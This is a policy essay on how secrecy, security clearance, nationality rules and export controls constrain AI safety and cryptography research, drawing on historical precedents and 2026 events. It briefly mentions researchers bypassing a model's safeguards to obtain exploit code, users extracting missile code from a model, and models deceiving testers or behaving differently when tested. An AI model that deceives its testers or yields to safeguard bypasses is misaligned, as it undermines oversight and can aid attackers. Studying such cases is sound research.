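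The physicist's subject is a bigger problem for her, because the Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons and the production of their materials as Restricted Data from the moment it exists, whoever paid for it. People call such information "born secret". In 2001 the Energy Department applied the category to SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that a private Australian company had developed. The department has declassified a good deal about enrichment, so the correction might be safe to print, but she would have to give the department the paper to find out, since only it can decide.

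A researcher's contract with the developer might let the company read her draft 60 days before publication and remove confidential material. The company could strike out the model's name or the number of attempts even if it had no view on national security.

Agreements with intelligence agencies are much stricter. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from the book, even though the government had not claimed in court that it contained secrets. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for current and former members of the intelligence services to disclose security information from their work without authority, even if the disclosure does no damage. A GCHQ officer on loan to AISI would presumably still be bound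 by the Act.

A journalist who hears about the draft could ask AISI for it under the Freedom of Information Act. Section 23 of the Act lists GCHQ, which includes the NCSC, as a security body, but does not list AISI. Under that section, AISI could withhold any comments the NCSC had sent it on the paper without considering the public interest. To withhold the rest, it would need another exemption, such as section 24, which requires it to weigh the public interest in secrecy against the public interest in release. In 2021 a tribunal accepted that a public body may cite both sections in the alternative, without saying which one applies. AISI could therefore lawfully refuse the journalist's request without revealing whether GCHQ was involved.

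These exemptions allow AISI to refuse a request but do not forbid it to publish. It could post the paper immediately if it chose to, unless a contract or classification prevented it.

Contracts are probably the most common obstacle for AI research, since nearly all privileged access to closed models depends on an agreement. They also require the least justification, because a company can keep findings secret without an official describing the damage disclosure would cause, and members of the public have no right to challenge its decision.

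### Secrecy from 1940 to 2012

Scientists set the best precedent for secrecy before any government demanded it. In 1940 Leo Szilard and other physicists withheld several papers on nuclear fission, including one with a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. According to a history of classification that Mark and Scher quote, German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Withholding the papers might have achieved much less if more people had known the result, if the physicists' opponents had not needed it, or if there had been no war.

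Wartime secrecy also had drawbacks, which the economist Daniel Gross measured in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023). During the Second World War, the US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 patent applications, forbidding the inventors to disclose their work. It lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross compared the affected inventions and companies with others. The orders seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended. They also reduced later invention that built on the secret work, and made it harder to turn that work into products. Companies that had received orders moved their patenting away from the affected fields, and the shift lasted until at least 1960.

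That persistence matters for AI safety because a researcher who loses one paper to secrecy may spend the next ten years on subjects less likely to be made secret. The comparison is imperfect because safety findings often lack the commercial value of an invention. The army may also have picked inventions that would have followed an unusual path anyway.

The NSA came into conflict with academic cryptographers in 1977, when one of its employees, Joseph Meyer, warned an engineering society that a forthcoming conference might break arms export law. The NSA said he had acted on his own. Martin Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, to spare the students the legal risk. In 1978 the government put a secrecy order on an encryption device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent. It lifted the order within months,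 after protests.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, which the researcher could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Some researchers took part, and the NSA asked for few changes.

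Public research on encryption later made secure online payment possible. It may also have given foreign governments better codes, as the NSA had feared, and any resulting loss of intelligence would be secret. But suppressing the academics' work would not have permanently kept the ideas from other countries. By about 1973, British mathematicians at GCHQ had worked out the essentials of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. American academics found them independently three or four years later. Britain did not acknowledge the GCHQ work until 1997.

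In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to print an article by Howard Morland explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no clearance and had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The government invoked the Atomic Energy Act, and a federal judge blocked the article. About six months later a newspaper published a letter containing similar information, and the government dropped the case. Mark and Scher call this the only case in which a court has directly addressed born secrets. No higher court ruled on it, so nobody knows whether the doctrine would survive a challenge today.

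The injunction did little to protect the secret, and the trial drew far more attention to Morland's article than a small magazine could have. Still, no country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb because of the article. A bomb also requires nuclear material and a large industry, so the design alone may have been less dangerous than the judge feared.

In 1985, after defence officials had pressed scientists to withdraw unclassified papers from conferences, President Reagan issued directive NSDD-189. It covers federally funded fundamental research, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish. If national security requires control of such research, the government must classify it. Otherwise, agencies may not restrict its conduct or publication unless a statute allows it. The White House reaffirmed the policy in 2001.

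Under the directive, officials can't leave a paper unclassified and also attach a vague condition that the researcher check with them first. This would help the physicist less than she might hope, because a charity funds her, a company gives her access, and the directive leaves statutes such as the Atomic Energy Act in place. The directive also has no force in Britain, where AISI decides publication limits for its largest grant programme case by case.

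By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US government had helped to fund both teams. That December, its biosecurity advisory board recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the papers without the details needed to repeat the experiments. Because the research was unclassified, the board could not require this.

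Officials tried to design a system for sending the missing details to the scientists and health agencies that needed them, but never produced a workable one. Meanwhile, the board learned more about the results, including that ferrets infected through the air had not died. In March 2012 it backed full publication of both revised papers, Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6, with the minority still considering Fouchier's too risky. Both papers appeared within three months, and nobody has publicly linked an outbreak to either.

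### The encryption statement of December 2026

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed the encryption weaknesses in a joint statement on 5 December. Their researchers had found them separately while testing unreleased models. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They did not say which algorithms were affected, how they found the weaknesses, or exactly when. They named NIST's post-quantum standards, encryption methods designed to resist quantum computers, as a safe alternative. Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027.

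No public evidence shows that officials classified the companies' own work. But Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's NCSC, said his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). A finding that a company in San Francisco holds as confidential information could thus also be a state secret in Britain.

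In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) understands that the outsiders who know the details are sworn to secrecy. If they spoke, they could lose access to information about the most important event in their field during their careers. That threat could silence a cryptographer who thinks the companies have made a mistake as easily as one who wants to leak the method.

When asked why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred questions to the NSA, which suggests that the agency had a large part in the decision. The companies said they had stressed the need to move quickly, which may mean they were impatient with officials, but VandeHei reports that the NSA issued its public warning sooner than the companies expected. The companies would very likely have withheld a method of attacking live systems even if no one had asked them to.

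The NSA's influence is easier to see in the research that companies stopped. *消息称美国国家安全局拟对 AI 密码学研究实施大范围限制* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, says that Anthropic's AI-driven cryptography research had been on hold since October and that Google had effectively halted its own in November, at the NSA's request. Officials can later release a result they kept secret, but they may have none to release if the project stopped.

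The NSA was also considering a rule that AI companies must show it every major code-breaking discovery made with AI before anyone else sees it, according to 杨. Reuters could not establish whether the rule would be compulsory or who would enforce it. Even if it were formally voluntary, a company that needs official goodwill to release its next model would find it much harder to refuse than an academic in 1981, who could ignore the NSA's objections and publish. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports another proposal, which would limit commercial users' ability to find weaknesses in encryption with AI. University cryptographers would then lose access to a research tool as well as to other people's results.

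The US government has a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to reveal security flaws it finds. Soghoian argues that it leans towards secrecy and probably does not cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. If it does not cover them, officials were deciding whether to reveal such attacks without published criteria, and outsiders who disagreed had no way to appeal.

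### The argument from dangerous knowledge

People who favour withholding a finding usually rely on an argument with four premises:

1. The finding would give someone substantial help in causing serious harm.
2. That person does not already have it and would not soon discover it independently.
3. Withholding it would keep it from that person.
4. The harm avoided would be greater than the harm secrecy does, including to people who could have used the finding to protect themselves.

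Withholding the finding is right for as long as all four conditions hold. The graphite measurement of 1940 fits them well, but the hydrogen bomb article fits them poorly, because its information was of limited use without an industry to apply it and became public anyway.

The encryption findings probably satisfy the first premise, at least for governments. Whitehouse did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery, and said it would remain a matter of national security. The discovery would therefore have to be kept from the best-equipped people, who are also the most likely to make it themselves.

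That makes the second premise the weak one. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months of each other, or close to it, which is good evidence that a third could. 杨 mentions one estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that is right, and a Chinese laboratory looks in the right place with enough computing power, secrecy might last about three months from the date of discovery. VandeHei dates the private conversations with the government to the summer, so much or all of that time may already have passed. The NCSC's deadline for moving the highest-priority British systems to post-quantum encryption is the end of 2030. Secrecy could help defenders who can move in weeks, but it can't plausibly last until everyone has moved.

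The third premise also weakens once people know that a secret exists. A mathematician who hears that a widely used method has a flaw knows there is something to find. Likewise, if the physicist publishes only that the literature on one enrichment step contains an error, she has already told a weapons programme where to search.

The main objection to the whole argument is that nobody can check an unpublished result. This matters because the argument's first premise is itself a claim that needs checking. In the bird flu case, the board thought the papers less dangerous once it understood what had happened to the ferrets. Outsiders could identify the problem with Dual_EC, the weak random number generator that NIST kept at the NSA's request, because they could read the standard. A mistaken safety finding might frighten companies into a needless and expensive upgrade, or reassure them about a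 dangerous model.

Reviewers with security clearance can partly answer this objection. Whitehouse called the encryption discovery new and valid, and the NCSC has the expertise to judge. But the NCSC's information came from the NSA, and Whitehouse did not describe any independent British test, so his statement provides less assurance than separate work by two teams would.

In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) supports giving defenders time before publication but opposes slowing the research itself, because rivals will not stop and because people come to trust encryption after it survives attacks. She won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, and has a commercial interest in the field as co-founder of a company that sells encryption products. Her position would allow a delay in publishing a method but not the pause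 the NSA requested. The pause might still be justified if the companies could not protect their results from theft, but that is a reason for them to improve their security, and the case for a pause weakens as they do.

The danger of some knowledge is therefore a good reason to delay publication briefly while someone fixes the problem. It is a much weaker reason to keep findings secret indefinitely, especially when several laboratories are working on the same question.

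### Where partial disclosure works

A finding usually has parts that need different treatment. The people at risk need to know what it affects and what to do about it. Other scientists need to know how strong the evidence is. An attacker wants the method. Partial disclosure works when someone can release what the first two groups need without revealing the method.

In November, Anthropic privately shared a separate set of results on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards, with several cryptographers. On 30 November it published them, and an independent group of cryptographers released its own analysis, which found no practical threat to the standards in use. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to*, praises this arrangement but notes the irony that the group's website appeared before the results, and people took it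 as a sign of disaster. Cryptographers could soon check the rumours against the published results, which they could not do with the other findings.

The joint statement of 5 December met both concerns in one respect. The companies said the post-quantum standards were unaffected, which told organisations such as banks what to switch to without explaining the attack.

It worked less well for anyone who had to decide what to replace first. A hospital may have hundreds of devices using several kinds of encryption and can't replace them all at once. If it knew which algorithm was weak, it could start with the devices that used that algorithm. Soghoian fears that organisations without this information will rush their upgrades and break important systems. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week in which mixed messages left even security experts unsure how serious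 the threat was, while cryptocurrencies plunged and cybersecurity shares rose.

The withheld details also leaked through the official advice. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance of 2 December told operators of sensitive systems to find and remove several encryption methods. From the algorithms it flagged, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, inferred that the discovery might be a way to attack 256-bit elliptic curves, a common type of encryption, without a quantum computer. He may be wrong, but foreign intelligence agencies can read the same guidance, so withholding the details may have left the public guessing without making it much harder for attackers to work them out.

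Health agencies watching for dangerous mutations in wild bird flu viruses wanted the same research details that a malicious scientist would have wanted. Withholding those details from everyone would have deprived the agencies too, so officials needed a way to share them selectively, but they had not set one up before the crisis. An access intermediary could do so in advance, with a list of qualified reviewers and a date on which it must reconsider each restriction.

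The physicist could disclose much of her finding without naming enrichment. She could publish the model's version, the state of its refusals, and the fact that it corrected a published error about a sensitive nuclear subject in 12 of 50 attempts. Readers could calculate that, if the attempts were independent, this result is consistent with a true rate of about 14% to 37%. A weapons laboratory could check the answers and publish how many it agreed with. The physicist would still need the Energy Department's view on whether even this much was Restricted Data, and the developer's consent to name the model.

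Many AI safety findings contain no dangerous method. If a model lies to its testers in 12 of 50 attempts, a full description of the test helps other researchers a great deal and criminals very little. Anyone who wants to withhold that result needs a reason other than danger, such as a trade secret in the test logs, and removing a few lines usually resolves that concern.

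## Security clearance as a condition of research

A cryptographer who offered to check the encryption attack that Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding might first need a security clearance, because British officials learned of the attack through classified channels. Before granting one, officials investigate the person's past, finances and contacts. An identity check only establishes who someone is, and an employment check also covers whether they may work in the country and have described their career truthfully. None of these checks measures skill in cryptography, which colleagues have to judge.

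People can't get clearance just in case they need it. In Britain, the department responsible for a post decides whether it requires clearance, and an organisation must then sponsor the applicant. A university scientist therefore can't apply in spring to be ready for a model that arrives in autumn, unless they already have a role that requires clearance.

### The British and American levels

The British rows in this table follow the government's guidance, *National security vetting*, as updated in September 2024.

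| Level | What officials examine | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standard (UK) | Identity, right to work, employment history, unspent convictions | OFFICIAL material; exceptionally, supervised access to SECRET material |
| Counter-terrorist check (UK) | The above, plus a security questionnaire, employer's records, spent convictions and MI5 records | Work near people or sites at risk of attack, or with information useful to terrorists |
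| Security check (UK) | The above, plus credit and financial history | Regular unsupervised access to SECRET material; occasional supervised access to TOP SECRET |
| Developed vetting (UK) | The above, plus a full review of finances, a detailed interview and interviews with referees | Regular unsupervised access to TOP SECRET material |
| Secret (US) | Questionnaire; criminal, credit and other records | Secret material |
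| Top Secret (US) | The above, plus interviews with the applicant and people who know them | Top Secret material |
| L (US Energy Department) | As for Secret | Secret material, but only the lowest grade of Restricted Data |
| Q (US Energy Department) | As for Top Secret | Material up to Top Secret, including Restricted Data on weapon design |

The baseline standard is an employment check, and the British government does not count it as clearance.

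Britain relies heavily on residence in granting clearance, because vetting officers need records they can examine. For developed vetting, AISI asks applicants to have lived in the country for five of the past ten years, including one unbroken year. A 1995 executive order generally limits clearance in the United States to citizens, though an agency may give a foreigner with special expertise limited access for a particular project. Export law can also exclude foreigners from unclassified technology.

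People refused clearance have uneven rights of appeal. Existing British staff and contractors can appeal within their organisation and then to the independent Security Vetting Appeals Panel, but the panel does not hear appeals from people applying for a new job. Under the American order, applicants get written reasons, as far as secrecy allows, and can reply and appeal to a panel. American courts very rarely review the merits of the decision.

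### Waiting times

Britain's vetting service aims to finish 85% of counter-terrorist and security checks in 25 days, and 85% of developed vetting in 95. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) found that the service had fallen far short of these targets, completing 15% of the lower-level checks and 7% of developed vetting on time in its worst months of 2022.

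The service has since recovered, according to the minister responsible, Dan Jarvis, who told Parliament that it was meeting all its targets (Jarvis, 2025, *United Kingdom Security Vetting*). When asked in a parliamentary question for the longest recent wait, he declined to give it, saying that detailed figures could prejudice national security (Jarvis, 2026, *Defence*). The service can meet its targets even if 15% of cases take much longer, and Jarvis said that the time depends partly on how complex someone's background is. AI researchers who have studied and worked in several countries are probably over-represented among the slow cases.

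American figures are more plentiful but harder to compare. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) puts investigations at 60 days for the group that includes Top Secret and 40 days for the group that includes Secret. These figures exclude the slowest tenth of cases, the initial paperwork and the final decision. Defence contractors' staff wait an average of 243 days for Top Secret and 197 days for Secret from start to finish, according to figures that officials presented to an advisory committee and the recruitment site ClearanceJobs reported. The final decision now takes longer than the investigation.

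Government-wide averages for late 2025 were lower, at 205 and 92 days. Jones's *DCSA Processing Times* notes that the council first printed the Secret figure as 104 days, then changed it to 92 without explanation. GAO, Congress's audit office, also cites inspectors who found that several intelligence organisations had not accurately recorded how long clearances took. The contractor averages are probably the best guide for a university researcher, who would also apply from outside government.

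About 80% of people whom American agencies vet can start work before the final decision, though that estimate is based on incomplete data from agencies. Starting work does not necessarily give them access to classified information. The process is much faster for people who already have clearance. Within the Defense Department, officials accept an existing clearance in about two days when someone moves to a new organisation that requires the same level of clearance or lower.

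### What the institutes require

The AI Security Institute (AISI) requires everyone it appoints to meet the baseline standard and strongly prefers people who could pass a counter-terrorist check. Some jobs require higher clearance. AISI's *Expression of Interest* notice for its chemical and biological team makes every appointment conditional on developed vetting, which AISI sponsors. Some of the engineers who build its secure computing systems need a security check.

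The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, the general notice for its cyber team, requires only the usual baseline security standard, though some roles may need more. That team tests models before release and works with the NCSC. The same requirement applies to the team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested. According to the institute's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert of mid-2026, its staff can use reasoning traces from several developers, which few outsiders see.

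AISI thus lets people without formal clearance work with some of the developers' most closely guarded material. This is good evidence that access to an unreleased model does not in itself require clearance.

The notices set no separate rule for secondees, who would presumably need whatever the post requires. British government contractors need at least the baseline standard if they handle government assets. Grant holders face the lightest conditions. The AI Security Institute stated no clearance requirement for the Alignment Project. Doctoral students could collaborate on a project but could lead one only if the university employed them.

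CAISI's published list of tasks does not include a general clearance requirement. Scale AI's chemistry benchmark suggests that an outside partner can join the centre's unclassified work without clearance. A partner in one of its classified tests would need clearance.

Outsiders without clearance can still study deception, build tests, examine open-weight models and look for ways to monitor an AI system's behaviour. AISI's transparency team does much of its work on open-weight models and collaborates with outside groups such as METR. A chemist who wants to join AISI's work on weapons risks has a much harder time, even if the task involves no secrets, because the clearance requirement applies to the whole team.

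### The Atomic Energy Commission fellowships

In 1949 the US Congress imposed a loyalty investigation on students whose research was entirely open. The students held fellowships in sciences related to nuclear energy, funded by the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme. The National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, chose the fellows on scientific merit without asking about their politics. Fellows who needed secret information already had to pass an FBI investigation.

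In May the press and Congress learned that one fellow doing open research, Hans Freistadt, was an avowed Communist. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, at first defended the award because Freistadt had no access to secrets. He then gave way and agreed to require all fellows to take a loyalty oath and swear that they were not members of the Communist Party. Freistadt lost his fellowship, and the University of North Carolina dismissed him from a part-time teaching post.

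The council accepted the oath and statement too, but its board voted on 24 May to oppose any further restriction. Senator Joseph O'Mahoney nevertheless proposed an FBI investigation of every fellow as a condition of the commission's budget. The Senate passed his proposal by voice vote on 2 August. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949) reports that the FBI would investigate and the commission would decide, whereas an earlier version had let the Attorney General decide.

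O'Mahoney wanted fellows to meet the same standard as federal employees. The Federation of American Scientists' *Supplement to FAS Newsletter* (1949) sorted his supporters into groups. Some wrongly thought that the fellows had access to atomic secrets. Others expected the fellows to do secret work later, and thought it cheaper to investigate them before paying for their training. The largest group held that the government should not educate anyone of doubtful loyalty. The federation was campaigning against the measure, so its account may be unfair to his supporters, but the argument for investigating fellows before training them is reasonable if most were future weapons scientists.

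Oppenheimer (1949), who had led the wartime bomb laboratory, recalled in *A Letter to Senator McMahon* an official panel's estimate that atomic programmes would involve at most 15% of scientists even in the most relevant fields. He also doubted that investigating someone at 20 could predict their loyalty at 30. He pointed out that radioactive isotopes, the main peaceful product of atomic energy at the time, depended on a discovery by Frédéric Joliot, a Communist, and his wife.

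Leo Szilard, another nuclear physicist, thought the council had already conceded too much. He argued that if the sworn statement was reasonable, it was also reasonable to check whether it was true, and then to investigate everyone else with a federal grant. He proved partly right. The FBI requirement followed within months, and a congressman tried to extend it to the planned National Science Foundation, where the FBI itself would certify loyalty. The Federation of American Scientists reported that the head of the National Academy had protested to President Truman. Congress dropped the FBI certification from the foundation's final law in 1950 but kept an oath and a sworn statement for its fellows.

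Congress made FBI investigations of atomic energy fellows a legal requirement and kept the condition in later budgets. The protests of 1949 came before the first investigations, so they are not evidence of whether the number of awards fell or their subjects changed. Testing that would require data on awards by field for several years before and after the investigations began, ideally compared with a fellowship scheme that had no investigations. Refusals alone would be a poor measure of the effect, because Congress had found one avowed Communist among the fellows and the physicist Enrico Fermi expected full investigations to uncover very few doubtful candidates. Delays and students' decisions not to apply could have had a larger effect.

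The scientists' response could also have reduced open research. The federation advised the commission to limit its fellowships to people who needed secret information, and advised the council to stop running the scheme, so that a future science foundation could support everyone else without investigations. This would have protected the principle, but until the new foundation had money, students in open fields would have had fewer awards, and a security agency would have chosen its fellows without the independent council. An access intermediary that refuses to apply a clearance rule today would face the same choice.

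### How much research time clearance can cost

Suppose ten researchers each have a 12-month grant to test a model, for a total of 120 months of work. They apply for clearance on the first day and can do nothing useful until it arrives. Officials refuse one of the ten, and the group cannot replace that person. The 10% refusal rate is invented. The delays are Britain's target times, assuming every case takes exactly that long, and the average waits for American contractors.

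| Clearance | Delay | Months lost to waiting | Months lost to refusal | Total lost, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK security check | 25 days | 7 | 12 | 19 |
| UK developed vetting | 95 days | 28 | 12 | 40 |
| US Secret | 197 days | 58 | 12 | 70 |
| US Top Secret | 243 days | 72 | 12 | 84 |

For the longer American delays, the refusal rate has little effect on the total. If officials refused two researchers instead of one, the Top Secret total would rise only from 84 months to 88, because every researcher would already have lost most of the year to the delay.

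Real groups can reduce the loss by working while they wait. If they spent half the waiting time usefully, for example by building the test on an open-weight model, the Top Secret loss would fall to 48 months, and a three-year grant would lose about 30% of its research time instead of 70%. The wait takes up a larger share of a shorter grant. AISI recommended four to six months for the Alignment Project work it funded directly, so a 197-day wait would last longer than the whole project. Some short posts still have clearance conditions. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised a 12-month research job that required candidates to be eligible for a security check.

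Tests before a model's release may last only days or weeks. Nobody who applies for clearance when the model arrives will get it in time, so requiring clearance effectively limits the work to people who already have it. Most of them will be officials, defence contractors or staff of national laboratories. A policy of accepting any cleared expert could therefore exclude nearly every university group, even if officials never refused one.

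### When the extra material is worth the wait

The best argument for requiring clearance is that it lets researchers see things they otherwise could not. The example gives a rough test of whether that access makes up for the delay. A Top Secret delay leaves the group 36 of its 120 months of work, so each cleared month has to be worth more than three uncleared ones. With a British security check, each cleared month has to be worth only about 1.2 uncleared ones.

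Cleared work on nuclear weapon design easily passes that test, and so does an attack on a copy of a classified network. Research on whether a model deceives its users would rarely pass it, because secret material adds little to such research and cleared researchers take on secrecy duties that may stop them from publishing what they find.

The argument therefore supports clearance for people who need particular secrets much more than for everyone who works on a sensitive subject. A group studying chemical weapons risks might need one cleared chemist to grade the answers while nine uncleared colleagues wrote the software and ran harmless trials. Even if the chemist waited eight months for an American Top Secret clearance, the group would lose eight of its 120 person-months that year if the chemist passed. The other nine would have to trust the chemist's grades, so a second cleared chemist might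 be worth losing another eight person-months.

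## Nationality rules and export controls

A nationality rule excludes a chemist because of her citizenship, along with all her compatriots, most of whom would have passed a security clearance check. Officials who refuse her clearance have at least looked at her finances, contacts and past, and she can correct a mistaken finding about her contacts more easily than she can change her citizenship.

Many rules combine vetting with nationality. An American security clearance generally requires citizenship, then an investigation. Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme uses nationality to decide whom to investigate. American export law uses nationality to decide who needs a licence before receiving controlled technology.

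### The deemed-export rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of goods, software and know-how that have both civil and military uses. If an engineer in Boston explains a controlled chip-making process to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, the law treats her as having exported it to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs* and the regulations themselves lead an employer through roughly these questions:

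1. Do the regulations cover the information at all? They leave out published information and the results of open research.
2. Is it controlled "technology" or source code? Technology here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product.
3. Is the recipient a foreign person? Citizens, green-card holders (permanent residents), refugees and people with asylum are not.
4. Will there be a release? The definition reproduced in Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* covers inspection that reveals the technology, and spoken or written exchanges of it.
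5. Which country counts? It is the one where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residence, so an Indian citizen who later became a permanent resident of Britain counts as British.
6. Would sending the technology to that country require a licence, with no exception available? If so, the employer must apply, and must keep the person away from the controlled work until BIS decides.

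A citizens-only rule is therefore much stricter than the deemed-export rule, which exempts permanent residents and lets many other foreigners receive most technology freely.

Universities rely heavily on the first question. Under BIS's *Part 734*, information counts as published if the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Part 734 defines fundamental research much as President Reagan's 1985 directive did, and the researchers must not have accepted any proprietary or national security restrictions on it. A Chinese doctoral student can work on such a project and discuss its results with anyone without a licence.

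Neither exclusion fits closed models well. Their weights are not published, because the public can't copy them. The research exclusion covers what a project produces but, under a note in the regulations, not controlled technology released to researchers for use in the project. If a developer lent its weights to a university, the exclusion could cover the resulting paper but not the weights.

The terms of access can also remove the exclusion from the results. A sponsor may review a draft to check that it doesn't accidentally reveal the sponsor's proprietary information without affecting the exclusion. But if researchers agreed that a developer could block an embarrassing finding, the finding would lose the exclusion until that restriction ended. Berkeley Lab, an American national laboratory, warns its staff that accepting limits on team members' citizenship has the same effect. A nationality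 condition can thus bring a project under export rules that would not otherwise apply. The project might still not need a licence, depending on the answers to the remaining questions on the list.

A researcher who only types questions into a closed model never sees its weights, so there may be no release of the model. But the model's answers can themselves be controlled technology. Just Security gives the example of a user who gets a model to write code for a missile guidance system. Testers who try to extract weapons information are more likely than most users to receive controlled technology this way.

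### Britain's Academic Technology Approval Scheme

The Foreign Office introduced the scheme in 2007 to keep foreign postgraduate students from acquiring knowledge useful for weapons of mass destruction. It later added advanced conventional military technology, and in 2021 it extended the scheme to researchers. The scheme covers subjects including computer science and artificial intelligence. Citizens of the European Union, the United States, Japan and several other countries are exempt.

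Everyone else who needs a visa for such work must first get a certificate. Applicants describe their project, education, funding and publications, and officials decide each case individually. Official advice has been to allow at least 30 working days. A certificate covers a particular project at a particular institution, so someone who moves to a substantially different subject may need another.

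The doctoral student in the imagined Leeds group might already hold a certificate for a thesis on industrial control systems, but that would not settle whether she could use an American model. If the developer wanted to send Leeds controlled technology, her citizenship would matter under American law, because a student visa does not make her a permanent resident of Britain. She could pass an individual British check and still need an American licence that her British supervisor would not need.

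### The directive of 12 June 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both built on the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

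An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. According to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, the official wanted the models locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before exporting either model anywhere in the world or releasing it to any foreign person in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published by Dawn. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on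 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality as they used the models, so that night it switched both off for everyone, including Americans, although the rule was aimed at foreigners. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explained that cloud customers register with an email address, can disguise their location with cheap software, and are not asked for their nationality. An American could also forward the models' answers to a foreigner.

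The rule probably covered slightly fewer people than Anthropic's phrase "any foreign national" suggests, because the regulations do not count permanent residents as foreign. But a company that can't identify foreigners can't apply this exception, because it can't identify permanent residents either.

*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) says that every model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but other researchers could repeat the comparison if they had Amazon's report. More than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives made a similar point, according to *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News. They called the Mythos models good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and asked the government to lift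 the directive.

### Was access to the models an export?

BIS often sends "is informed" letters, which tell one company privately that a particular export needs a licence. Most have concerned chips and chip-making equipment going to China. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive to Anthropic as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says the directive's breadth was also new.

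Lutnick relied on two provisions to require a licence for any foreign person to use Fable 5. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, in the export regulations, allows BIS to require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

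Critics also doubted that using a model remotely is an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if the agency already had it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS's rules do not treat potential access to technology as a release. The government would most likely reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

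In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the legal authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. He has suggested that individual answers could count as technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. That interpretation would cover the missile code, but it is a poor fit for a letter that restricted two whole models.

The government's case looks weak for ordinary customers and stronger for foreign employees who handle the weights. The distinction affects safety researchers who need full internal access, since that includes the weights. BIS has no standing rule that lists model weights, because the Trump administration abandoned one written under Biden. Another company-specific letter would therefore be the quickest way to restrict them.

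In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick on 18 June whether he had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires, whether unrestricted models could do the same things, and who decides when access can return. Five days later Legion, a litigation-technology company with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). A notice from Legion's lawyers, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), reported that the company dropped the case once access returned. The case ended without a ruling on whether the directive was lawful.

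### The list and the full return

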